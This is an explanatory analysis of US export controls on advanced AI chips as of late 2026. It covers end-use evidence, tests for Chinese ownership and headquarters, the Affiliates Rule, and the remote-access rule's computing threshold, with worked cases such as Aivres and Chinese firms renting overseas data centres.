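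BIS does not publish a list of documents that settle a red flag. The evidence a seller needs depends on the doubt, and evidence from someone other than the buyer is usually stronger. An electricity contract can resolve doubts about power, but it doesn't show who will log in to the servers. Incorporation papers help establish ownership, while the buyer's contract with its own main customer is better evidence of use. A seller can gather such evidence in good faith and still learn later that officials would have wanted more.

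### What an end-use statement proves

Sellers commonly ask the buyer to sign an end-use statement. In it, the buyer states where the goods will be, who will use them and for what, and promises not to pass them on without permission. For many licensed exports to China, the exporter must also obtain a statement through the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. American officials need the ministry's cooperation to inspect the goods later.

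An end-use statement is evidence of what the buyer claimed when it signed. If there are no red flags, that is often sufficient. Investigators can also compare the statement with later facts, and it gives the seller grounds to end the contract or withhold support.

An end-use statement is poor evidence about the future, and it does little to resolve a red flag about the buyer's honesty. If a distributor doubts that a company is really a hospital supplier, a second signature from the same director adds almost nothing. A statement also cannot cancel what the seller already knows. The buyer in Kuala Lumpur may certify that no Chinese company will use the cluster, but the engineer's conversation about Shenzhen is still part of what the seller knows.

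### The exclusion for commercial recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security made one exception to the remote access rule based on use, for "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers or social media companies". These systems choose which products, videos or posts to show each user. Without the exception, Chinese shopping and video companies would have needed licences for much of their ordinary business serving foreign customers from foreign data centres.

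BIS's stated reason is that such functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the models the rule targets. This is convincing for most of the dangers BIS lists, including weapons design and cyber-espionage, because a program that ranks products cannot plan an intrusion into a power company. It is less convincing for "weaponized disinformation", which is also on the list. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, partly out of fear that the Chinese government could influence what TikTok's recommender showed to Americans.

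However the term is defined, it describes software rather than the chips that a licence covers. The same H200s can rank products one day and train a language model the next without being rewired.

An operator has some ways to tell whether chips are running a traditional recommender or training a large language model. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored numbers for each user and product in very large tables, and do comparatively little arithmetic. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips doing arithmetic for days or weeks and exchanging results at regular intervals. The two jobs tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, which the operator can measure without reading the customer's data.

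But that difference is shrinking. In 2024 Meta described recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion weights, built on a variant of the design behind language models, and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou introduced a similar system, OneRec, in 2025. A newer recommender may therefore look much like a language model from outside. To be certain which it was, someone would have to inspect the code, the training data or the finished weights, which companies guard as trade secrets. Some customers also rent whole machines and run their own software on them, and the H200 has a "confidential computing" mode that hides a customer's work from the machine's owner.

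Occasional inspections could also miss short training runs. Suppose a platform has 2,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed. By the earlier arithmetic for a model with 70 billion weights, they could train on a trillion tokens in about six days, enough to change an existing model substantially. The cluster could then return to product recommendations well before a quarterly visit. Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 models, would take about three months and would be much harder to hide from an operator that keeps records.

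A platform can make verification easier by letting the operator log its jobs or by accepting machines that run only approved software, but a dishonest platform can refuse both and still sign the same end-use statement as an honest one. The operator could treat that refusal as a red flag, although many companies with nothing to hide would also refuse.

### Three hard cases

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars and came through companies without credentials, so the original seller might never have seen the institution's name. The count includes only chips explicitly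 mentioned in the available records, so the real number is probably higher.

The knowledge standard is harder to apply when the sale looks lawful. Suppose a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List orders 40 RTX 5880 Ada cards for a medical imaging laboratory, but its website also describes a laboratory it runs jointly with a state missile manufacturer. The order makes sense for medical imaging, but because of the missile work, the seller should find out which laboratory will hold the cards, who is paying for the project and who else will have accounts on the machines.

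Good answers, such as a named professor, a hospital grant and a separate server room, address the seller's doubt about the purpose, but perhaps not the doubt about the user. If the joint laboratory makes the whole university a military user, the seller needs a licence even for cards used only to analyse X-rays. The definition leaves unclear whether one laboratory is enough. The seller also can't rule out that the missile researchers will borrow the cards next year.

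The use of chips can change after they are sold. Suppose a Norwegian data-centre company buys 2,000 H200s and rents them to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations. Eight months later, the retailer starts using them to train a language model that answers shoppers' questions.

Whether the chip seller committed a violation depends on what it knew when it shipped. It should have asked the Norwegian company who the main tenant was, what the cluster would run and whether the tenant planned to use it for anything else. If the retailer had already advertised for language-model engineers in Oslo, the seller would have had to ask about that too. If there was no sign of the plan, the later change in use does not make the original sale a violation.

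The Norwegian company, however, has a new decision to make, because the EAR treat a change of use within one country as an in-country transfer, even if the machine stays in its rack. Morrison Foerster points out that the remote access rule covers such changes whether or not the holder of the chips took part in the original sale. The company must therefore ask what the new model does and how many chips will work on it, and get a licence if the job is large enough and falls outside the exclusion. The boundary of the exclusion is unclear. A chatbot that suggests shoes is arguably recommending products, but the same model may also write code, and the retailer could sell access to it.

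The remaining case is a civilian AI company with one military customer. A firm in Chengdu sells transcription software to hospitals and courts and also has one contract with a Chinese naval unit. It wants H200s, so its American supplier has to apply for a licence under the January 2026 policy and make the certification about end uses and end users.

Before signing, the supplier needs to know what the navy is buying from the firm, because software for typing up staff meetings is very different from software for analysing intercepted radio traffic. The supplier should also ask whether the navy's work will run on the new chips, whether the firm adapts its models for the navy, and whether the contract allows for expansion. A promise to keep the naval work on older machines would help, but the firm could still train a model on the H200s and then run it on those machines.

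The definition of a military user sets no minimum share of revenue, so the supplier still has to guess how officials will treat a firm that gets, for instance, 2% of its revenue from military business. Ending the contract might not remove the military connection if the firm publishes its models openly. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Meta's open Llama model into a tool for military intelligence, without being customers of Meta.

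### Whether sellers can police use after delivery

Chip companies object that they are being asked to control something they no longer own. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers, which sell to distributors, which sell to data centres, which rent to tenants. When someone changes the workload, the original seller may be four contracts away. Its contract may give it no right to inspect the machines, and even a visit would not show what they are running.

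The objection is only partly relevant to liability, because the law does not hold a seller responsible for every later use. Liability depends on what the seller knew at the time. Sellers can also turn down a buyer that will not name its tenants or give the address of its data centre. Buyers have often had to wait for advanced chips, so a seller that refuses a doubtful order may be able to sell the same chips to someone else. This is less true for a small distributor that relies on one order for half its annual revenue.

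Manufacturers often stay in contact with customers after delivery, handling warranty claims, supplying software updates and answering technical questions. If a company receives a support request from Shenzhen about a server it sold to Kuala Lumpur, that information comes too late to stop the first sale, but it is a red flag for the next order and for any further service. Kondi wants companies to treat compliance as an ongoing obligation and calls for meaningful checks on end users after a sale.

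The objection is weakest for cloud companies. They still control the machines, bill customers for time on them, and need data on power and network traffic to keep them running. They can also cut off a customer within minutes, which a manufacturer usually cannot do once it has sold a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly recognises this, since under the remote access rule it expects data centres as well as exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

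But a standard based on knowledge can also reward a company for collecting less information. A provider that analyses its tenants' workloads may discover a forbidden use and have to act, while a competitor that keeps only billing records may never find out. The warning against self-blinding clearly covers a provider that switches off its monitoring after a worrying report, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that never built monitoring and can cite its customers' privacy as the reason.

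## Buyers partly owned from restricted countries

A buyer can be open about how it will use its chips and still have Chinese shareholders. People may use any of four tests to decide whether such a buyer "is Chinese", and the same company can pass some and fail others.

| Test | Question | Effect on sales of advanced AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where will the chips be? | The seller needs a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (close partners aside), Macau and five other countries |
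| Headquarters | Where does the buyer, or its ultimate parent, have its headquarters? | The seller needs a licence anywhere outside the United States if the answer is an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Listed ownership | How much of the buyer do blacklisted parties own? | None for now, because BIS has suspended this test until 10 January 2027 |
| Nationality | What citizenship do the owners and staff hold? | None for the sale of a chip |

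Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. An American chipmaker may therefore need a licence to give a Chinese engineer in its Texas office the production details of certain semiconductors, but it doesn't need one to let the engineer run a program on an H200, because using a chip doesn't reveal how it is made. BIS exempted deemed exports from the chip controls it wrote in 2022 and 2023, so the licence requirements that affect such engineers mostly come from older rules.

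### The headquarters test

The October 2023 rule introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November that year. The test applies even in countries such as Norway, where exports do not need a licence based on destination alone.

A company's place of registration does not determine whether it counts as a buyer from a restricted country. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has its headquarters in Beijing, but its top holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

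The test is easy to apply when one company owns all of another, but harder when ownership is divided. If three Chinese companies each own a third of a firm run from Singapore, the firm is entirely Chinese-owned, but none of the three is obviously its parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the test without specifying what shareholding makes an owner a parent or what makes an office a headquarters. Companies can also relocate, as the start-up behind the AI agent Manus did in 2025 when it moved from China to Singapore. A seller dealing with a firm like that has to judge whether it really moved its headquarters or only changed its address.

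### The gap between May 2025 and May 2026

BIS issued that guidance on 31 May 2026 to end the doubt about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce, had incorporated the requirement for the stronger chips (3A090.a). The requirement for the weaker chips (3A090.b) had stayed in its original place in the regulations, so the law was clearer for them than for the stronger chips.

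BIS answered that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that its promise not to enforce the rule had never covered that requirement. This reading is reasonable because the promise concerned the rule's new obligations, but BIS took a year to state it explicitly.

The number of chips sold in that year is very uncertain. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one anonymous person in the chip supply chain put it in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If both accounts are right, many of the chips presumably reached Chinese subsidiaries through server makers and distributors that had no such letter, or came from other chipmakers. AMD did not answer Reuters' questions.

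The guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) interpreted this as including chips that had arrived without a valid licence. The guidance gave sellers no similar assurance. On BIS's reading, a company that shipped H200s to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary in January 2026 without a licence broke the law, and the guidance refers readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

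### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test applies whether or not a Chinese buyer has done anything wrong. The Entity List does depend on a company's conduct, but for most of its history it covered only the companies it named. BIS treated a subsidiary as "legally distinct" from its listed parent, so an exporter could usually sell to the subsidiary as if the parent were not listed. Listed companies could keep creating new affiliates, and BIS had to find and list each one. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes this problem as "whack-a-mole".

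In September 2025 BIS replaced that approach with its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties. It also counts shares held by companies on BIS's list of military end users and by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

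The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason for that length. BIS has yet to act on the public comments it received about the rule. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will take effect again when the suspension ends. The original version made no exception for contracts that companies had already signed.

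The Affiliates Rule would often add little for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of every Chinese company, listed or not. It would matter more for weaker products. An American distributor can now ship RTX 5880 Ada workstation cards to the Penang subsidiary of a listed Chinese company if it has no sign that the cards will go on to the parent, but it would need a licence with the rule in force. The rule would also cover the subsidiaries of listed companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries, which the headquarters test does not cover.

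### Counting the shares

The arithmetic under the Affiliates Rule is simple but can give surprising results. In these examples, X is on the Entity List and the other lettered companies are not.

| Ownership | Share that counts | Result with the rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| X holds 30% of A, and another listed company holds 25% | 30 + 25 = 55% | A is covered |
| X holds 30% of B, and an unlisted Chinese company holds 25% | 30% | B is not covered, but X's stake is a warning sign |
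| X holds 50% of Y, and Y holds 50% of Z | 50% of Y and 50% of Z | Y and Z are both covered |
| X holds 49% of C, and C holds all of D | 49% of C and none of D | Neither is covered automatically |

Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that exporters must add up the stakes of all of company A's restricted owners, even if the two shareholders are unrelated and don't act together. If the two face different restrictions, the strictest apply to A, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

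The chain from X to Z comes from Simpson Thacher's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions to Foreign Companies 50% or More Owned* (2025). Y is covered because X, a listed company, owns half of it, and Y's own holdings then count in full. Z is therefore covered, although X's economic interest in it is only 25% (half of a half). Company D is not covered, even though X's economic interest in it is 49%. If Z owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, although X's interest in it would be 12.5%.

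The rule extends only down the ownership chain from a listed party. A company is not covered merely because it owns a listed party or shares a parent with one.

### A 49% holding

A buyer that is 49% owned by a listed company is not automatically covered by the restrictions. However, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates*, BIS treats a significant minority stake, shared board members or other signs of control as a red flag for diversion. The seller would then have to satisfy itself that the goods were not really meant for the listed owner. If the seller knew that a listed party held shares but could not work out how many, it would have to apply for a licence or find an exception.

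BIS said it would apply the rule on a "strict liability basis", so a seller is liable even if it honestly didn't know who owned the buyer. Suppose a buyer's shareholder register from March shows a listed company holding 49%, and that company buys another 2% in June. A distributor that relies on the March register and ships in July has broken the rule.

During the suspension, sellers have no automatic duty to count shares in this way. They still may not supply a listed company through an intermediary, so a distributor needs a licence if it knows that the engineers of a listed 49% owner will take the cards. For H200s, a 49% Chinese shareholder can also be a problem, even if it is not listed. If hundreds of small investors hold the other 51%, that shareholder will probably win most votes, and BIS might regard it as the ultimate parent. A careful seller would ask BIS before shipping.

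### A Singapore company with a Chinese founder

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore wants to buy 400 H200s. Its founder and other Chinese citizens own 40% of it, and investors from Singapore and Japan own the rest.

Since 19 November 2026, the seller has needed a licence simply because the chips are going to Singapore. Before then, it probably would not have needed one. The founder's passport does not make the company Chinese under the headquarters test, and the 40% would not matter under the Affiliates Rule because none of the shareholders is on a list.

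If the same company put the chips in Norway, whether the seller needed a licence would depend on where the company is headquartered. If the managers work in the Singapore office, that supports the company's claim to be headquartered there. If the managers and engineers work in Shenzhen and the Singapore address is a rented desk, the seller has good reason to think the headquarters is in China. The seller should also find out whether the Chinese shareholders hold their stakes personally or through a company in China. The headquarters test concerns parent companies, so on a literal reading a Chinese citizen could personally own the whole firm without giving it a Chinese parent.

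### Aivres

Aivres, a server maker in California, began as the American arm of Inspur, a large Chinese server and cloud company. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. The American business, until then called Inspur Systems, changed its name to Aivres. It kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. In March 2025 BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries for helping to develop supercomputers for China's military. Five were in China and one was in Taiwan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Aivres was not among them.

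From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times investigation reported by Asia Times. IANS wrote that the servers then went to China, while Asia Times described them as serving Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. The difference matters because shipping the servers to China without a licence violated export controls, but letting Chinese customers use them remotely generally did not.

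Aivres's current ownership is also unclear. An Inspur company's 2023 interim report described Aivres as wholly owned, but the company's next annual report did not mention Aivres. The Wall Street Journal later found that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* chips reached a Chinese customer. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall, a state-owned technology group that is not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement. Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, still calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary.

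Inspur's one-third stake in Aivres is well below the 50% threshold in the Affiliates Rule. The rule would not cover Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it, because affiliates in the United States are excluded, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*. BIS may not be able to list Aivres by name either, since the statute behind the Entity List provides for a list of foreign persons.

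The headquarters test applies only outside the United States, so it doesn't stop Nvidia from supplying Aivres in California. It would matter if Aivres wanted chips for its own data centre in, for example, Norway. China Greatwall's rumoured control would then matter more than the one-third stake reportedly held by Inspur, which BIS has blacklisted, because that control would give Aivres an ultimate parent in China.

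Since November 2026, Aivres has generally needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as a US-headquartered company. Officials can therefore ask about the recipient's owners before the servers ship. Sales to most of Europe do not need a licence on the basis of destination alone.

RiCloud AI, a company in San Jose, is another case. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified Chinese ownership at two Nvidia customers, and its investigation with C4ADS traced RiCloud AI to a parent in Shenzhen. RiCloud AI had agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company. Deutscher notes that the whisky company made only $609,000 in profit last year, so the lease is worth nearly 200 times that. A seller would need to ask who would actually use the servers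 even if RiCloud AI's owners were all American.

### ByteDance's share of TikTok in the United States

ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The figure comes from the 2024 law that forced the sale. That law can treat an app as controlled by a foreign adversary when owners from such a country hold 20% or more.

That 20% threshold does not apply to chip exports. The US business is headquartered in the United States, and a 19.9% shareholder is very unlikely to be its ultimate parent. ByteDance is not on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would not count its stake, whatever the size. The US business can buy H200s for a data centre in Texas without an export licence. A data centre it built in Malaysia should qualify for the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, as long as the exporter filed the required reports.

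A data centre can supply computing power to a company that does not own it. If the Malaysian site supplied ByteDance with more than the remote access rule allows, its operator would need a licence unless the computing power was used for a commercial recommender system. This would be true whether ByteDance owned 19.9% of the operator or none of it, because the customer would still be headquartered in China.

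### What the remote access rule adds

The remote access rule keeps the headquarters test for deciding who needs a licence. It also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The bureau's summary of the rule gives no minimum ownership share.

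A customer can therefore have Chinese ownership that the inquiry should find but that does not lead to a licence requirement. If a Shanghai pension fund owned 3% of a Norwegian cloud company, for example, the stake would not make the company Chinese, but it could lead the seller to ask whether the fund's other companies will be customers of the data centre. The wording also refers to persons *in* those countries, which covers a Singaporean living in Shanghai but not obviously a Chinese citizen living in Singapore.

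For the Singapore company, a reasonable inquiry would start with the shareholder register and trace each corporate shareholder up to the people or companies at the top. The seller would then check for control that the register doesn't show, such as the right to appoint directors, vetoes over the budget, special voting shares and large loans. It would also have to ask where the managers work and who will use the chips, because the rule also covers indirect access. An innocent start-up may be able to answer these questions within hours, but an investment fund with hundreds of partners may have promised to keep their names confidential. The seller must then decide how much missing information it can accept.

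### A percentage line or a control test

The main arguments for a fixed percentage are cost and predictability. A distributor can compare a buyer's ownership register with the threshold without guessing what officials will think, and two distributors with the same register should reach the same answer. Treasury has long used a 50% threshold in its sanctions, so many exporters already have the databases and staff to apply one. BIS also wouldn't have to list every new subsidiary by name.

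The main weakness of a percentage threshold is that owners can keep their stakes just below it. The 19.9% stake in TikTok lawfully satisfied a statute, and a listed company could likewise get below a threshold by selling shares to friendly investors. A threshold can also miss control that comes with few or no shares. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of the three seats on its board. Many Chinese internet groups run their licensed businesses through contracts that give the parent control without any shares. Conversely, a threshold can cover too many companies, such as company Z, in which a listed company's economic interest was only 25%.

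Regulators can handle these cases with a control test, which depends on who can decide important matters. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, already uses this kind of test. It considers board seats, special shares and contracts as well as shareholdings, and it counts the power to decide even when nobody has used it. A company could fail such a test because a 1% owner has a decisive veto, and might pass even if a passive owner holds 55%.

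But that committee can demand confidential agreements from the parties and draw on intelligence, which a chip distributor usually can't do. A distributor may have only a few weeks and the documents the buyer is willing to share. Two honest distributors could read the same documents and reach different conclusions, and a cautious one might turn away any firm with a Chinese founder rather than study its voting agreements. The headquarters test has a similar problem, because identifying the "ultimate parent" can depend on who controls a company that has no majority owner.

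The Affiliates Rule combined the two approaches, with a fixed threshold at 50% and a duty to investigate below it. This makes stopping at 49% less useful to a dishonest owner, but it removes some of the certainty that a percentage was meant to provide. BIS could restore some of that certainty by stating when a minority shareholder counts as a parent for the headquarters test. Sellers would still need a reliable way to identify shareholders, which neither test provides where company registers are closed or out of date.

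## Renting computing power from a foreign data centre

A company in Shanghai can use Nvidia's best chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It rents them from a data centre in, say, Indonesia, sends its data there over the internet, runs its programs on the machines and downloads the results. Until 19 November 2026, the renting itself generally needed no US licence, even if the same company would have needed one to buy the chips.

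### Why renting was not an export

Under the EAR, exporting an item means sending it out of the United States or, for technology and source code, releasing it to a foreigner. BIS issues written advisory opinions to answer questions about how the rules apply. In one from January 2009, it concluded that supplying computing capacity through cloud computing, or through the older "grid" arrangement of pooled machines, was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

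The reasoning depends on what the customer receives. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign customer's remote use of a program did not count as an export if the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer that rents a chip likewise receives the results of its calculations but not the chip itself.

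Export rules were about moving items, so it was natural to read them as not covering rented computing power. This mattered little when the results were weather forecasts or film effects. But a Chinese AI developer can train a model on rented chips abroad, download the weights, and run them at home on whatever chips it has.

The opinions did not exempt the hardware. Shipping H200s to the Indonesian data centre was still an export, and under the headquarters test it needed a licence if a Chinese company owned the data centre. Chinese companies therefore had a reason to rent from foreign owners instead of building their own data centres abroad.

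### What Chinese companies rent

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The servers came from Aivres, the former Inspur company in California. A month later the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan (2026) describes both deals in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though Tan does not say how many succeeded.

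Tan called these rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026. In August, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies accessed Nvidia chips remotely. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, noted that such a list was unusual for an activity that broke no law. The review began a few days after a White House official accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, of accessing restricted chips through an unnamed party in Thailand.

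Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, puts the likely figure at the equivalent of around 670,000 H100 chips, if the press reports behind it are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about a million, which would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80%.

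### How section 744.24 works

The remote access rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR, an end-use control on the chips themselves, which applies when someone sends them to a data centre or changes what they are used for there. It does not redefine renting as an export. Wiley therefore describes the old exemption as much narrower but not entirely gone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

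Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs the licence. That could be a server maker in California, a distributor in Singapore or the data centre's owner. The control applies worldwide to chips and servers under entries 3A090 and 4A090 and to related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory classified on its own. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

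The seller must have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A server maker would find it hard to deny that knowledge if the data centre's investor brochure named ByteDance as its main tenant.

The access can be direct or indirect, and the computing power can go "to or for" the company. The volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either in one data centre or across "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole.

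A later change of use also counts as a transfer here, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it supplies a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold. Commercial recommender systems are exempt.

BIS reviews applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial for H200s going to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad. Under the rules as written, a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting B200s in Norway than of owning weaker H200s there.

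Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The comment period closes on 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to make changes before the deadline. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. An operator that cannot get a licence may have to choose between breaking a contract with its largest customer and losing its supply of American chips.

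### The threshold in chips

Aggregate TPP is a sum. The EAR's instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, tell exporters to add up the TPP of each chip. On that basis the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the threshold | First number above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
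| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |

The B300, a later Blackwell chip, gets its highest score from 4-bit arithmetic (13,500 trillion operations a second, times 4). Reaching the threshold takes 95 ordinary eight-chip servers with H200s, 42 with B200s or 28 with B300s.

The known rentals far exceed the threshold. If each of INF Tech's 2,300 chips has the same TPP as a B200, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

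A developer can still do a lot below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, so the same training would take about five months on 757 H200s. The 512 H800s used for R1's reinforcement learning total only 8.1 million TPP. The threshold would therefore slow, but not stop, a developer trying to repeat DeepSeek's work of 2024 and early 2025. It would be a much greater obstacle to a developer trying to match the leading models of late 2026.

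### Four cases near the threshold

Suppose a Norwegian provider rents chips to Chinese developers of language models, so that neither the destination nor the recommender exemption affects the answer.

The provider has 700 H200s, all for one Chinese customer. They total 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. The provider could add 57 more without reaching it. But if the contract gives the customer an option on another 300 next year, the supplier of the first 700 has reason to think the data centre will exceed the threshold, and should ask about the provider's plans before shipping.

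TPP also measures speed, but the amount of computing a customer gets from a cluster depends on both speed and time. A customer with 757 H200s for ten days can do as much arithmetic as one with 7,570 for one day, but only the second exceeds the threshold. It is less clear how a provider should count a customer that uses 2,000 chips over one weekend and none for the rest of the month.

If a second, unrelated Chinese customer has 700 H200s in the same building, the two together have 22,164,800 TPP. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all of them together. Descriptions of the rule suggest different readings, so a careful provider would add the customers' totals together. Wiley writes of computing power supplied to "an entity". Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves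 Chinese customers from the rest, which makes most sense if all the Chinese customers count together.

Counting all Chinese customers' chips together also fits the threshold's purpose better. If each customer had its own allowance, a building could hold ten Chinese tenants with 700 H200s each, and one developer could borrow capacity from the other nine. But counting them together has an odd effect on small customers, because a Chinese start-up renting 60 H200s could push a provider over the threshold if an unrelated customer was already renting 700.

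If a provider runs 400 H200s for the same customer at each of two sites, one in Norway and one in Sweden, the total is 12,665,600 TPP. If the provider runs the sites as one system that moves jobs between them, they are linked and need a licence. If each site has its own storage and job queue, they are probably not linked, and each is at little more than half the threshold.

The definition describes how the provider has set up its network, but the customer can do some of the linking itself. The customer could split reinforcement learning between the two sites, as the developers of INTELLECT-2 did, and send files between them over the public internet. If the sites belong to different providers, the providers may not know about each other. Tan warns that developers can spread a training run over several clusters to hide its size, and a control that depends on knowledge will often fail to cover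 this.

Subletting is the hardest of the four. Suppose the Norwegian provider leases 1,000 H200s to a software company in Oslo, which sublets 800 of them to a firm in Hangzhou. The Hangzhou firm then has indirect access to 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the threshold. Whether the provider has violated the rule depends on what it knew. It should at least have asked why a company with 30 employees wanted 1,000 H200s. A contract that forbids subletting without consent would help the provider's case, but it can no longer rely on that contract if it sees most of the logins coming from Hangzhou.

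The company in Oslo knows exactly what it is doing, but it doesn't hold the chips and has passed on only its right to use them. BIS would probably call this a change of end user and therefore a transfer by the Oslo company. The company could answer that it has transferred only computing capacity, which BIS said in 2009 was not subject to the EAR.

A Chinese cloud company might also rent 1,000 H200s in Norway and sublet them to Norwegian hospitals. No one in China would use the chips, but the provider would still be supplying computing power to a Chinese company, so on a plain reading it would need a licence. This seems a good candidate for approval because the provider can check the hospitals, although the Chinese company could later give the capacity to someone else.

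### Whether earlier deployments were lawful

Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about data centres that were already making large rentals to Chinese companies before 19 November open to challenge. Those statements go further than saying that such rentals needed no licence before that date and need one now.

BIS's wording could lead to a dispute. In its summary, BIS says that existing law already requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, but its guidance of May 2026 referred to exports "to" such companies. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H200s in 2025 for a building it had designed for ByteDance, the chips went to a Malaysian company but were arguably *for* ByteDance. If the older requirement covers such exports, the supplier needed a licence in 2025.

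There is much evidence against this reading. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR. In its October 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should deal with developers that train models on rented infrastructure, a strange question if the rule already covered most of them. In its May 2025 statement on training models for Chinese companies, BIS did not suggest that ordinary commercial customers required a licence. The new rule also refers to "new restrictions" and describes them as a "logical extension" of the old ones.

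BIS's argument is stronger for some arrangements than for others. In an ordinary cloud service, many customers share machines that the provider chose and runs. Some of the data centres in Southeast Asia have a single Chinese tenant. If that tenant chose the servers, sends its own engineers and has exclusive use of the machines for most of their working life, the foreign owner looks more like a landlord than a cloud provider, and the 2009 opinion fits the arrangement poorly.

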